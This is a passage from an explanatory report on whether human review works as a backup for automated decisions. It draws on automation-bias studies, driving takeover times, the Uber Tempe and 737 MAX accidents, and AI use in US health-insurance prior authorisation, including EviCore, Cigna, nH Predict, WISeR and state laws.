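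A recorded judgement also lets the organisation find disagreements without relying on the reviewer to notice them. If the nurse's answer differs from the software's, the system can send the file to a second nurse, much as two radiologists who disagree about a mammogram take it to a consensus meeting. The first nurse may still doubt her answer, but she can't withdraw it unnoticed. This method requires a full human judgement on every file, and it misses errors that the nurse and the software both make. An organisation that uses human review as a backup could apply the same method only to referred files.

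### Explanations, confidence displays and workload

Designers often have the machine explain its answer to help reviewers, but the results are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. If a refusal reads "no physiotherapy on record" and links to the list of attachments, the nurse can check it in seconds. A paragraph on why physiotherapy usually comes before a scan may persuade her without helping her find the letter.

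Citations may not give reviewers an easy way to check the machine's answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing citations at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. Even so, the physicians had been asked to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, and doing so didn't protect them when a source appeared to support the wrong one.

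Confidence displays have had a more encouraging result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these displays (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

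The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. Besides displaying confidence, the traffic light gave the physicians the judgement of three other models. A light based only on the original model's confidence might not work as well, since it would be green when that model was confident but wrong. The three other models could also all be wrong, and a physician who had learned to rely on the colour would then have less reason to look further.

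There is less evidence about workload. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without time pressure. The experts made 560 assessments with AI support. When judging whether the share was above 25%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 cases and corrected a wrong one because of correct advice in 29. They followed wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but when they did, their estimates appeared to be further off under time pressure. Giving reviewers more time might therefore reduce the size of their errors without reducing the number, though the comparison rests on descriptive statistics alone.

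Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people caught with each approach. A reviewer who looks only at borderline grades will miss answers the AI graded confidently and wrongly.

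## Whether a person can take over in time and with the necessary skill

The third premise of the argument for a human backup is that the correction takes effect before the harm. A nurse can reverse a wrongful refusal with a few clicks, but a driver or pilot has to take control of a moving vehicle or aircraft. That requires enough time, knowledge of what is happening at that moment, and the skill to act on it. A person who lacks any one of these can fail, even with plenty of the others.

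### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, usually including taking control when something goes wrong. Operators therefore get little practice at controlling the process before they have to do so under abnormal conditions. Taking over then requires above-average skill and a below-average workload, which they are unlikely to have.

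An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Operators need to know the plant's current state as well as how it works in general. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over in an emergency has not had this preparation. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

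Whether a person can take over in time depends on how fast the failure develops. Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown where the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, heavily practised responses can give the operator more time.

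Her short paper relies more on reasoning and examples than on experiments, but it includes a testable prediction. She warned that the automated plants of her day might be relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

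### What "fallback" means in a car

Driving has the most exact vocabulary for who takes over when an automated system can't continue. *J3016 201806* (2018), a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving systems into levels by who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback.

| Level | What the person does while the system drives | What happens when the system can't continue |
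|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watches the road throughout and corrects the system at any moment | The person is already responsible and takes over |
| 3 | May look away, but must stay able to respond | The system asks the person to take over |
| 4 | Nothing, within the system's operating limits | The system brings the car to a safe state by itself |

In this report's terms, level 2 relies on monitoring, level 3 on referral and level 4 on a safe default. The standard calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped at the roadside.

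Under *Level of Driving Automation*, a level 3 user must respond only to requests to intervene and to failures of the vehicle itself that affect driving. People often assume that the user must also catch hazards the system misses, but if the system fails to see a lorry and never asks for help, the user has no duty to have seen it. Level 3 therefore shares the usual weakness of referral, which is that the system does not ask a person for help with problems it fails to detect.

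### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The mean time from a request or hazard to the driver's response was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing another visual task, when the alert was only visual, and when they had not practised a takeover earlier in the experiment. They responded faster in urgent situations, so part of the variation comes from drivers who saw no reason to hurry.

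The average takeover time is a poor measure of whether a backup is safe, because the slowest drivers have the accidents. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres before taking control.

These figures also measure when a driver acts, and a driver can act before being able to drive well. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation handed back control. This is Bainbridge's distinction between having time to respond and knowing the state of the system.

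Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 systems in many countries, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before the car begins its own stopping manoeuvre. This is well above the pooled average takeover time, but the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took longer. In 10 seconds a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so the system has to detect problems much further ahead on a fast road.

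Rules about what drivers may do while the system is driving also affect the takeover. In China's level 3 pilot programs, drivers may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave their seats or unfasten their seat belts, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

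The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier movements when predicting its path, which made it harder to determine that she was crossing. When it recognised an emergency, it was designed to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need.

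The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At 45 mph, it would have needed about 22 metres to stop, a distance it travelled in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Even if she had braked the instant she looked up, the car would not have stopped before reaching the woman.

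The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called this a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made both systems available again and allowed its own software to brake as hard as its limits permitted even when braking couldn't prevent a collision.

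The 5.6 seconds were enough for an operator watching the road to react, but this operator needed a prompt and got none. Uber's car did all the driving, as a level 4 system would, yet relied on a person to monitor it constantly, as at level 2. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), avoiding crashes is part of the system's job from level 3 upwards, but Uber had left much of that job to the operator. An earlier alert might have saved the woman, but software that couldn't classify her would also have raised many false alarms.

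### Level 3 cars in 2026

Private buyers can now order few, if any, new level 3 cars. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 with a top speed of 60 km/h, later raised to 95 km/h, but has left it out of the updated S-Class and EQS, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that Drive Pilot was also the only certified level 3 system for US drivers, and worked there only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight at up to 40 mph. BMW sold its system from 2024 to mid-2026. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW blamed weak demand and is still developing the technology.

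China approved its first two level 3 models in December 2025, for use in parts of Beijing and Chongqing. In February 2026, a manager at Changan, which makes one of them, said the models weren't yet on sale to private buyers, as People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* reports. BYD was still road-testing its level 3 system in December 2026, and one of its executives has said commercial use could begin in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). A mandatory Chinese safety standard for levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027.

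None of this shows that drivers failed to take over. The German makers gave cost and limited usefulness as their reasons. According to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, BMW's level 3 system worked only in slow traffic on approved German motorways and cost about 146,000 Czech crowns (roughly 6,000 euros), while its level 2 assistant works hands-free at up to 130 km/h.

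Part of the cost of a level 3 car comes from relying on a human backup. The car must be able to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond, so the maker needs duplicate steering, brakes and power supplies. The buyer therefore pays for much of what a level 4 car needs, but still has to stay awake to take over if necessary.

### A safety case that relied on the pilots

Aircraft makers must show regulators what would happen if a system failed, and they may count on the pilots' response. Boeing counted on it for MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

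Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if it persisted, cut power to the motor moving the tail. Partly for that reason, it rated the failure as "major", a category that requires less protection than "catastrophic". A 2019 NTSB report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that failure also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

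In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House of Representatives committee criticised Boeing's optimistic assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no description of the system they were trying to counteract.

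Even the right response can come too late. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the air pressure. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut power to the trim motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Recovery was possible, but two of the three crews known to have faced the fault in service lost the aircraft. A safety case can rely on pilots only if ordinary crews will respond correctly nearly every time. Before letting the 737 MAX fly again in 2020, the FAA required both more training and changes to the design that made safety depend less on the pilots' response. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower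 a pilot pulling on the control column.

### Doctors who find less without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually direct test of Bainbridge's prediction about lost skill. It studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

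| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If it reflects a real loss, the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients when they worked alone. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

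The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods and had no centres that went without AI throughout. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres' workload had grown sharply. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The last row of the table is another reason for doubt, because doctors using the highlighting software found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived, even though such software usually increases detection. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain both falls, although doctors who had become less careful might also do worse with the software.

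Three months is a short time for experienced clinicians to lose a skill. They may instead have begun scanning less actively because they had got used to software pointing things out. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but either would have the same effect on a patient examined while the software was off.

### Ways to keep people able to take over

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Pilots do both, and in 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let crews fly manually when conditions allowed. Crews can rehearse rare events in a simulator, but Bainbridge notes that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. The 737 MAX crews had trained for a runaway tail surface, but without the other alarms that accompanied it in the accidents.

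The Polish results suggest that unaided practice may not be enough to maintain skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of the examinations without it, far more practice than most organisations would schedule, yet their skill may have declined. One possible reason is a lack of feedback. Bainbridge says that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness, and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never learns of it.

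Rotating people through first decisions can supply that feedback. The insurer could send a random tenth of its files to nurses, who would decide before seeing the software's answer and then compare it with their own. If nurses working alone err on 5% of files and the software on 2%, doing this for 10,000 of 100,000 files would add 300 errors, or fewer if the comparison led nurses to correct their mistakes. The insurer would also learn how well its nurses judge. But nurses who only compare their answers with the software's may learn to copy it, so the insurer would also need to check some files against the facts later.

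Neither approach gives a person more time to respond. A well-practised driver who is reading still needs several seconds to look up and understand the road. When harm can occur faster than a person can respond, the only remaining option is to give the system a safe default instead of relying on the person.

Relying on an automatic safe state also has a drawback. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few procedures or automated systems would work without people's ability to vary what they do. A car that stops whenever it meets a situation it can't handle can't improvise a way round a fallen tree. An organisation can keep both protections by having the system enter the safe state first and then giving a person as long as necessary to take over.

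### Which decisions have a safe default

A default is safe only if the system can hold it until someone is ready to decide, and if waiting there does little harm.

| Situation | What the system can do if nobody responds | Who bears the harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Car in slow traffic | Stop | Its occupants and other drivers, if it blocks a lane |
| Chemical process that is easy to halt | Shut down | The company, through lost production |
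| Aircraft in flight | Keep flying, if it can | Everyone on board |
| Doubt about a benefit already in payment | Go on paying | The public purse, and the claimant if she must repay |
| New request for treatment | Refuse, wait or approve | The patient, the insurer or both |

SAE International uses the term "minimal risk" because a car stopped on a fast road can still cause a crash. Bainbridge uses aircraft as her example of a system that an operator must stabilise because nobody can shut it down.

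A denied treatment also has no safe default. While the insurer lists a request as "pending", the effect on a patient who needs the treatment is the same as a refusal. Automatic approval would be nearly harmless for a knee scan, where the main risk is wasted money, but for an operation or a toxic drug it could injure someone who should never have had the treatment.

An organisation can sometimes split a decision so that part of it has a safer default. For prescription drugs that need prior approval under Medicaid, US federal law requires an answer within 24 hours and allows for a 72-hour supply in an emergency. This works because a pharmacist can dispense a few days of medication while someone reviews the request. It wouldn't work for surgery, because a surgeon can't provide part of an operation while the review continues.

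## Health insurance, where the machine may approve and only a clinician may refuse

American health insurers often won't pay for a treatment unless the doctor has asked permission first. This process, called prior authorisation, is the one behind the knee scan in the earlier examples. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* counts the decisions in one part of the market, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare.

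Some insurers apply a human-first rule only to refusals, which a clinician must decide. Their software approves requests that clearly meet the coverage rules and sends the rest to a nurse or doctor. Aetna, a large insurer, told the news organisation ProPublica that it automates some approvals but never a refusal on grounds of medical necessity. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that decision trees have generated approvals for some time.

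### Why the two outcomes get different treatment

Wrongly approving a scan costs the insurer the price of the scan, but wrongly refusing one may leave a patient without care he needs. In late 2021 EviCore, which reviews requests for insurers, twice refused a heart catheterisation for John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio man who was short of breath. The procedure generally costs around $3,500. EviCore later approved a cheaper stress test, and Cupp died of cardiac arrest about 36 hours after having it. Three of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted thought the catheterisation appropriate, while the fourth would have chosen the stress test.

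Nobody can be sure that the procedure would have saved him. A rule against refusal by software would not have helped, because EviCore already allows only doctors to issue a final refusal.

The argument for a human backup first assumes that a person will see the software's errors. When the software can approve requests but not refuse them, this is true of wrongful refusals, because a person sees every file the software would have refused before the patient gets an answer. Nobody sees the software's wrong approvals, which matters most when the treatment itself could injure the patient.

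Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues weighed the benefits and risks of AI in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, published in Health Affairs in January 2026. They think AI could automate approvals, fill gaps in the information doctors send, and make appeals easier, according to Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. Filling gaps may be the largest benefit. EviCore says it most often refuses requests because the doctor left out necessary information, so software that immediately asked the clinic for a missing physiotherapist's letter could prevent a refusal without judging the request itself.

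However, the group's Stanford HAI policy brief, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warns that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process". It adds that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias. The time saved may also be modest. Healthcare Economist (2026) reports that AI mostly automates the simplest requests, which were the least costly to review, while people still decide the complex ones. One provider complained that bots keep asking questions, so the review queue keeps growing.

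The main objection to one-sided automation is that choosing whose request gets a review is already a decision about the patient. Only patients whose requests go to a clinician have to wait and risk a wrongful refusal. If engineers train the software on past decisions, it will send clinicians the kinds of request that reviewers used to refuse, whether or not those refusals were right. In *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Norman and Tahir quote Mello as saying that AI could "replicate a bad human system" in this way, though her group also found benefits.

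A clinician can't easily correct for this, because she sees only the flagged files and doesn't know that similar requests were approved without a clinician reading them. She may also be more inclined to refuse. Radiologists seem to become more willing to report cancer when they think it is common, and a clinician who knows that the software has already approved the easy requests has reason to expect problems in the others.

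### How a threshold raises refusals

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month, and its software estimates the chance that each one meets the coverage rules. Of the requests they review, the insurer's clinicians refuse 80% of those that don't meet the rules and wrongly refuse 5% of those that do.

| Software's estimate | Requests | Requests that fail the rules | Refusals if clinicians review them | Wrongful refusals among these |
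|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or higher | 7,000 | 140 | Software approves them all | None |
| 75% to 95% | 2,000 | 200 | 250 | 90 |
| Below 75% | 1,000 | 500 | 425 | 25 |

With the threshold at 75%, clinicians review 1,000 requests and refuse 425. If the insurer raises it to 95%, they review 3,000 and refuse 675. Refusals rise by 59%, although the software refuses nothing and the clinicians are as strict as before. Wrongful refusals rise from 25 to 115 because most of the extra requests should be approved, and clinicians refuse some of them by mistake.

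A rise in refusals doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly, because even clinicians who never made a mistake would refuse 200 more requests at the higher threshold. But 36% of the extra refusals in this example are wrong, compared with 6% of the original ones. The change prevents 160 wrong approvals and adds 90 wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal does more than about 1.8 times the harm of a wrong approval, the higher threshold does more harm than good, even before counting the cost of 2,000 more reviews.

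An insurer may see this differently because it pays for every wrong approval, while the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. If the insurer enters only its own costs, the cost rule for thresholds will lead to too much review.

### The dial at EviCore

In 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that EviCore, which belongs to the insurer Cigna, could adjust its threshold in this way. EviCore reviews requests on behalf of plans covering about 100 million people. Its algorithm, which some insiders called "the dial", can approve a request but can't refuse one. Five former employees said the company could change how many requests went to its nurses and doctors. It could get more refusals by sending them every request with less than a 95% chance of approval, or fewer by sending only those below 75%.

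EviCore had a financial incentive to refuse requests. Under some contracts it took on the cost of claims and kept all or part of the savings. Former employees said it adjusted the algorithm without clients' knowledge when it wasn't saving enough to justify its fees, and sent fewer requests to review when doctors or employers complained about refusals.

Cigna, replying for EviCore, said that it uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden", and that the teams developing them work separately from the reviewers to prevent conflicts of interest. The employees' account could still be true, since software that can only approve requests may still approve fewer of them. Separating the teams doesn't help much, because refusals rose in the worked example even though the clinicians knew nothing about the threshold.

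The refusal rates are weaker evidence. EviCore refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, compared with about 7% in Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But insurers hire EviCore to review specialised and expensive procedures, where a higher rate may be justified. Refusal rates also exclude requests that doctors never make. After Vermont's Medicaid programme hired EviCore, requests for cardiology scans fell by 38% in a little over a year. EviCore attributes such falls to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests, while doctors say that fighting the company discourages legitimate requests. Neither side can prove its explanation without knowing which patients went without a scan.

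Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that tie payment to reduced claims. Connecticut's regulator found more than 77 violations in a review of 196 EviCore files, but fined the company only $16,000, or about $200 per violation.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

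One former EviCore doctor said she had to decide at least 15 cases an hour, leaving at most four minutes for each. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described much faster reviews at Cigna itself in *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. Cigna paid the claims that matched, and company doctors could refuse the others in batches without opening the files. They refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

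Cigna answered that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine claims. It also said that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. That timing matters because these patients risked a bill rather than a missed test. Whether PxDx counts as AI doesn't affect how much the doctors checked. Cigna could argue that a doctor has nothing to judge when two codes don't match, but in that case the software has made the decision and the doctor has only signed it. The review would then be almost entirely nominal, even though the system formally let only a doctor refuse a claim.

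Patients have sued Cigna in California over PxDx. *Minute Order* (2026) gives them until 15 October 2026 to ask the court to certify the case as a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected.

### A predicted length of stay

Software can also influence a refusal by giving the reviewer a number to match. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million earlier patients to estimate how many days of further care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, says internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline.

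One percent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no freedom to disagree with the software. If it applied to a whole caseload, they could let one patient stay longer, but only by ending another's care earlier than predicted. Either way, an override would count against the employee who made it, even if she clearly recognised the error.

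The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used the nH Predict tool in place of clinicians to cut off care. A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool guides families and care providers and doesn't decide coverage. The widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from the complaint and is the share of refusals reversed on appeal. Very few patients appealed, so it can't be used to work out how often the tool was wrong overall.

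The court has not decided who is right. It dismissed several claims in 2025 but let two contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The surviving case therefore depends on whether the company kept that promise, and a refusal could break it even if it was medically correct. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid for plans that didn't deliver the promised review, which would mean a member could have lost money without receiving a wrongful refusal.

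*Order* (2026), issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over performance evaluations of the staff who recommend how much care patients get, which could confirm or undermine the account of the 1% target. It doesn't have to hand over the source code. The court accepted evidence that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which narrows the dispute over policies to skilled nursing facilities.

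In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. Both dates may be postponed. The *Minute Entry* of 1 September (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) records that she let UnitedHealth amend its defence, extended the deadline for the families' experts and asked both sides to propose other changes. The new defence relies on a doctrine that restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

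Members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans have brought a similar case in Kentucky. In the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), they allege that Humana's contractor forced nurses and doctors to follow nH Predict exactly. Humana calls this "categorically false" and says physicians make each refusal individually, using Medicare's criteria. It also says the tool played no part in the care of at least one named plaintiff. In August 2025 the judge dismissed the claims brought under state statutes and allowed four others to proceed, including breach of contract and fraud. An *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky sets 15 October 2026 as the deadline for requesting class certification, with Humana's response due in January 2027.

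*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the doubling when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents from as far back as 2017.

The figures can't show that nH Predict caused the rise. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, so the new staff, their targets or the tool could each have contributed. The pandemic also changed who needed such care. The Senate staff recommended that Medicare's managers keep predictive tools from unduly influencing human reviewers, which implies that they didn't think a doctor's signature was enough.

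### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, the government's own plan, has long required prior authorisation for very few services. A pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is testing wider use of it. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to last six years, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* explains that the pilot covers 13 services and that private companies review the requests using AI and their own clinicians. The services include steroid injections and knee arthroscopy.

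When CMS announced the pilot, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make any final decision that a request didn't meet Medicare's rules. But CMS pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews avoid, adjusted for quality measures, so the clinicians work for companies that can earn more from refusals. Requiring clinicians to make the decision doesn't remove this incentive, though the quality adjustment may restrain it, depending on how heavily quality is weighted.

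Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* repeats the best-known approval figures, which come from The Washington Post. In Texas, about 62% of requests received approval at first, rising to 84% after a physician's review, so physicians approved roughly 58% of the requests that didn't pass the first stage. The percentages don't show whether software or clinicians made the first decisions. If it was mainly software, the physicians were doing what one-sided automation requires of them, but if clinicians had already refused those requests, more than half of their refusals were reversed.

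Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but the comparison is unfair to WISeR because CMS chose services it suspected were overused. The Texas figures also cover only the first weeks or months.

Evidence on delays comes mostly from critics and providers. The *Snapshot Report* from Sen. Maria Cantwell's office found longer waits, using hospital association data from 16 hospitals in Washington State. The digital-rights group EFF quotes one provider who had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that WISeR issues with a decision. Such complaints show that some patients waited a long time, but not how many. Rep. DelBene's office (2026) published a letter in June asking CMS for decision times and for the numbers of requests approved, refused and dismissed in each state. The letter suggests that CMS had not yet published full official figures.

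The pilot's future is also uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that WISeR counts as a rule that Congress can overturn. The Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026) describes the background to an attempt to overturn it.

### What the laws ask of the clinician

Several laws now restrict refusals by software on grounds of medical necessity. They differ in how much they ask of the person who refuses.

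| Rule | In force | Limit on refusals | What it asks beyond a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations | 2024 | A physician or other suitable professional must review a refusal before the plan issues it | Relevant expertise, and a decision based on the individual patient |
| California SB 1120 | 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | The clinician must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
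| Texas SB 815 | 2025 | Automated systems may not make a refusal, wholly or partly | Insurers' reviewers must open their use of such systems to state inspection |
| Nebraska LB 77 | 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal | Insurers must disclose their use of AI |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually | Independent medical judgement, without relying solely on another source's recommendation |

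Nebraska's "sole basis" test is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can point to almost any human involvement as a second basis. CMS used similar language in 2024 when it told Medicare Advantage plans that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending care. A reviewer who looks at the notes and then follows the prediction every time might still comply. Texas has the strictest wording, since a doctor who adopts a machine's recommendation has arguably let it make part of the decision, though much depends on how the regulator interprets "partly".

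Of the five rules, Arizona's most directly requires the clinician to use judgement. It also requires individual review, and California's requires a clinician to consider the patient's history. Refusing claims in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would be hard to reconcile with either requirement. An inspector could use records of when files were opened to show that nobody had read them. It would be much harder to prove that a doctor who spent four minutes on a file had merely followed the software. None of the five rules sets a minimum review time or requires the clinician to record her own view before seeing the software's recommendation.

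EviCore's dial would probably satisfy most of these rules, because its software never refuses anything. California's ban on software that delays care might be used against it, since requests sent to a clinician take longer than automatic approvals. But such a strict reading would also prohibit the ordinary referrals that make human review possible. California also requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically, which could expose a badly chosen threshold if the regulator asks for the results.

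State laws also leave out many patients. They generally don't govern Medicare Advantage or the plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through an employer. Norman and Tahir report that the Trump administration is trying to override state regulation of AI.

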